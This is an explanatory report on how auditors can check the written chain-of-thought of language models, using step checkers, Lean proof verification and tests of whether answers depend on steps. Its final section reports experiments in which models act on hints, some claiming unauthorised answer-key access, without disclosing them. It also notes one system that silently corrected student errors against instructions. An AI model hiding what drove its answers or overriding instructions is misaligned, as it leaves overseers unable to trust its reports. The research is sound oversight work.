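| Inputs unlike the training data | Often not to the eye | Compare new inputs with the training data before the model processes them |

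## Checking the written reasoning of language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Given a sum, it may write out the calculation line by line before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, often in a separate "thinking" text.

An auditor can compare a written step such as "2 × 9 = 18" directly with the reference reasoning, whereas a saliency map shows only which pixels affected an output. But the written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced it, and reasoning written before the answer is only one possible influence, along with the question itself, a similar exercise in the training data, and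 computation that never appears in the text. Written reasoning therefore needs a test of fidelity, like any other explanation.

### Three checks on one sum

Someone buys 3 packs of 12 pens and 2 packs of 9. The reference reasoning is that 3 × 12 = 36, 2 × 9 = 18, and 36 + 18 = 54. Suppose a language model produces these two solutions on different occasions:

| | Solution with answer 52 | Solution with answer 54 |
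|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 3 × 12 = 36, 2 × 9 = 18, 36 + 18 = 54 | 3 × 12 = 36, 2 × 9 = 16 |
| Is each step valid? | Yes | No, 2 × 9 is 18 |
| Do the steps lead to the stated answer? | No, they lead to 54 | No, 36 + 16 is 52 |
| Does the answer change when a step is changed? | Unknown without a test on the model | Unknown without a test on the model |

The solution with answer 52 is an example of an answer conflict. An auditor could see that the steps and the answer contradict each other without working out the sum. Since the steps are valid and cover the whole question, the answer must be wrong.

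The solution with answer 54 contains a reason conflict. The written steps alone cannot have produced 54. The model may have computed 18 and written 16, or it may have reproduced the answer to a familiar exercise. A model that only reproduces familiar answers will fail on a new sum.

If the model had written "2 × 9 = 16" and then answered 52, its steps would have led to its answer, and only checking each step would have found the error. An auditor therefore needs to check both that each step is correct and that the steps lead to the stated answer.

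The text alone cannot show whether the answer depends on the steps. To test this on the correct steps, the auditor can:

1. delete everything after "2 × 9 = 18", including the answer;
2. change "3 × 12 = 36" to "3 × 12 = 37";
3. have the model give its answer immediately, without further reasoning;
4. do the same with the unaltered text, for comparison.

If the answer changes from 54 to 55, the model used the altered line. If it stays at 54, the model got the number some other way, perhaps by redoing the multiplication. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and then prompts for the final result. The paper calls steps that barely affect the result "decorative".

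### An early test of written explanations

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) studied whether bad explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. It tested four language models of the GPT-3 generation on three sets of 250 questions. Each prompt included 6 to 32 worked examples with explanations for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting. The explanation came before the answer in some prompts and after it in others.

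One set consisted of artificial puzzles. A passage might state that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, along with similar facts about other people. The question is who hangs out with a student. A correct explanation repeats the two relevant sentences, so a program could check it. In another set, the model had to combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore two misleading ones, and the researchers checked those explanations by hand.

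They judged whether each explanation agreed with the passage ("factuality") and whether it led to the stated answer ("consistency"). Their published percentages imply these error rates for InstructGPT, the main model in the study:

| Questions | Order in the prompt | Answer wrong when the explanation misstates the passage | Answer wrong when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Answer first | 86% | 7% |
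| Puzzles | Explanation first | 65% | 33% |
| Paragraphs | Answer first | 88% | 27% |
| Paragraphs | Explanation first | 94% | 24% |

Answers were wrong much more often when the explanation contradicted the passage. Checking whether the explanation led to the answer was less useful in three of the four settings, where 82% to 95% of explanations did. On the puzzles where the model answered before explaining, this check would have caught 9 of the 113 wrong answers, while comparing the explanation with the passage would have caught 104. In the fourth setting, puzzles where the model explained first, only 65% of explanations led to the stated answer, and the check separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the comparison with the passage did (68.8% of cases against 66.5%).

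Ye and Durrett also used the check to raise accuracy by about 22 percentage points. When a puzzle explanation misstated the passage, they rejected the answer and moved on to the model's next candidate. This gain is close to a best case, because the passage itself contained the reference reasoning. The models are also long out of date, and InstructGPT answered only 54% to 62% of these questions correctly.

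### Right answers reached through wrong steps

Later research has concentrated on mathematics, where experts can judge each step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open-source language models and had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics mark the earliest wrong step. Many solutions with the right final answer contained one:

| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Share with a wrong step |
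|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% |

The annotators counted a step as an error if it was false or if it lacked a necessary justification, so some of these steps were not false. Solutions with a wrong answer but no wrong step were rare, at under 1%.

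On hard problems, even a perfect check of the steps would be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Nearly all wrong answers have a wrong step, so $h$, the conflict rate among wrong answers, is close to 100%. The rate among correct answers, $c$, rises from 3.5% on school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so $h/c$ falls from about 29 to about 2. Wrong steps in solutions with correct answers are still faults, and they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to publish the proof or reuse the method.

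Stronger models have had the same problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. Of the solutions with the right final answer, only 14.3% from OpenAI's o3-mini and none from DeepSeek R1 were correct throughout. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found invalid reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers had picked 32 questions for this test on which another model's right answers had always come from invalid reasoning, so the GPT-5 and o4-mini figures are not general error rates.

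The gap between right answers and right reasoning also appears outside mathematics. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that in a small sample of 30 legal arguments by GPT-4-turbo, 60% reached the right answer and 50% were right from start to finish.

### Finding the first wrong step

In benchmarks for checking reasoning steps, the task is often to find only the first error, because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. For example, if a model writes "2 × 9 = 16" and then "36 + 16 = 52", the second step is correct addition but uses the wrong number from the first.

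Even experts find it hard to check written reasoning. *ProcessBench* gave its annotators reference solutions because they were so hesitant on difficult problems. Three people marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. *ProcessBench* discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three never agreed. Among the remaining solutions to school problems, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of those without an error but only 66.7% of those with one. For Omni-MATH, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, but they suggest that one reader's verdict on a hard solution is weak evidence.

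For models that act as checkers, Zheng and colleagues combine two rates. Let $p$ be the share of sound solutions that the checker passes and $q$ the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

On *ProcessBench*, which is scored from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9 in 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses 200 solutions GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts marked 42% of the 1,860 steps as wrong. At finding the first error, GPT-5 scored 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to judge steps, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Newer models may do better, but the drop shows that a good score on easier solutions doesn't guarantee a good score on harder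 ones.

The harmonic mean is low for checkers that approve almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B had an $F_1$ of 2.5, although the ordinary average of $p$ and $q$ was 49.4. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones. If such a checker reports no errors, the auditor learns almost nothing. Before relying on any checker, an auditor can insert known errors into sound solutions and count how many the checker finds.

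A checker can also be too strict. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models looked for illogical steps in their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions on which people had confirmed such a step, but also 40 of the other 56. An auditor would have had to review about three false alarms for each real error.

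### What a formal proof checker adds

A formal proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Its verdict is in the strongest category of reference reasoning, and it doesn't depend on a reader's patience or a language model's judgement. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that Lean guarantees each accepted step is sound even if the proof is unfinished, so it can help locate an error. For the sum, Lean would accept 36 + 18 = 54, reject 2 × 9 = 16, and accept a proof that 2 × 9 is not 16.

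Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question. If a language model misreads the purchase as 2 packs of 12 and 3 packs of 9, Lean will still accept 24 + 27 = 51, because the arithmetic is correct. Lean also works only on formal code, so the written reasoning must first be translated, usually by another language model, and the translation can change the meaning.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Another changes "there is a point at least as high as every other" to "for every point there is one at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. According to the paper, current translation systems accept both versions along with the correct one.

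Ordinary symbols can also have a different meaning in Lean. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out that subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This does not affect $n^2 - 1$ when $n$ is odd, because the result is never negative, but it can change the meaning of other statements.

The most worrying translation errors are those that repair a mistake before Lean checks it. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports any errors in ordinary language. Experts who reviewed its work on 137 proofs found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean could not process the statement until the error was fixed. The language model fixed it despite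 instructions to preserve errors, and Lean then approved a step that the student had not written.

The system also translated the corrected steps back into ordinary language, and some students found their mistakes by noticing the difference. An auditor can find mistakes the same way, by comparing each translated step with the original. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model for this comparison, which scores whether the two versions have the same objects, assumptions and direction of implication. This may catch many errors, but the result again depends partly on a language model's judgement.

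A rejection by Lean is also ambiguous, and only a proof that the step is false shows that it is wrong. Guo and colleagues found that their system rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, often because its library lacked a necessary result. These made up about three in ten rejections, because correct steps were much more common than wrong ones. *Magenta* (2026) therefore sorts failed proofs into faults in the mathematics and faults in the code, and counts a missing result, a timeout or an unclear case as a fault in the code.

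Some tasks also use a different logic from Lean's. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), Lean's results matched 99.0% of a benchmark's "true" labels but only 36.6% of its "false" ones. The benchmark counted a statement as false if it didn't follow from the given facts, whereas Lean requires a proof that it is false. For example, if a patient's record doesn't mention a fever, the benchmark's rule would count "the patient has a fever" as false, but Lean could not prove that it is. Lean also cannot test whether a medical premise is true, or whether the model used the reasoning it wrote.

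### Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

Changing a step can give a misleading result if the text still contains the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave language models worked solutions to school problems and asked for the answer. He combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong final line, which covers both solutions to the pen sum:

| Steps | Final answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
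|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The final line affected the model's answer far more than the steps did. An auditor who changed a step but left "The answer is 54" in place would probably see no change and wrongly conclude that the model never uses its steps. An auditor could also make the reverse mistake and overestimate how much the model uses them. Corrupting the last third of the text lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when that part included the answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia had removed the line beforehand, so most of the large drop came from the answer line rather than the reasoning around it.

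Larger models were misled less often. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer from the final line every time, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. But the 32B model was given a milder version of the conflicting line and could answer 30% of the questions without any steps, so size may not explain the whole difference. The models also did not write most of the solutions themselves, so the experiment shows more about how they respond to finished text than about how they produce it.

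A step may have mattered even if changing it leaves the answer the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) got little information from altering single steps, because models could recover the answer from the remaining steps. A solution to the pen sum might calculate 36 and later check it by adding 12 + 12 + 12, so the auditor would have to change both lines.

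*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a method that avoids editing the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points, have the model continue many times from each, and count how often it reaches its original answer $a$. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the importance of step $i$ is

$$P(a \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_i) - P(a \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

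If the model gives the answer 54 in 60 of 100 continuations that start just before a step and in 95 of 100 that start just after it, the step's importance is 0.35. The study found that two lines in which a model seems to check its work can look equally important when only one affects the answer. It also found that larger models and "thinking" modes did better mainly because they already favoured the right answer before the first written step. In such cases, every line may be valid but have contributed little to the answer.

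### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Disclosure experiments add an influence to the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. In those cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

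Of the 10,276 influenced answers, 69.7% came with an acknowledgement. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
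| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

An earlier experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found much lower rates of acknowledgement. Young reports them as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in his own study. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the two studies. The rates also depend on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge gave 68.3%, while a second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three language models, gave 98.9%. The second method put the overall rate at 82.6%. Young's study also has no control for answers that might have changed without the hint. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but both experiments found that models often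 leave out something that affected their answers.

The text available to the auditor also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint only in its thinking text, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint nowhere. An auditor who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

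Even when a model's explanation leaves out a hint, checking each step can expose the mistake. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and no valid argument from true premises leads to a wrong answer, so the written argument must contain a false claim, an invalid step or a gap. Finding this flaw shows that the answer lacks support, but not that the hint caused the answer. To show that, the auditor has to remove the hint and run the question again, several times if the model's answers vary.
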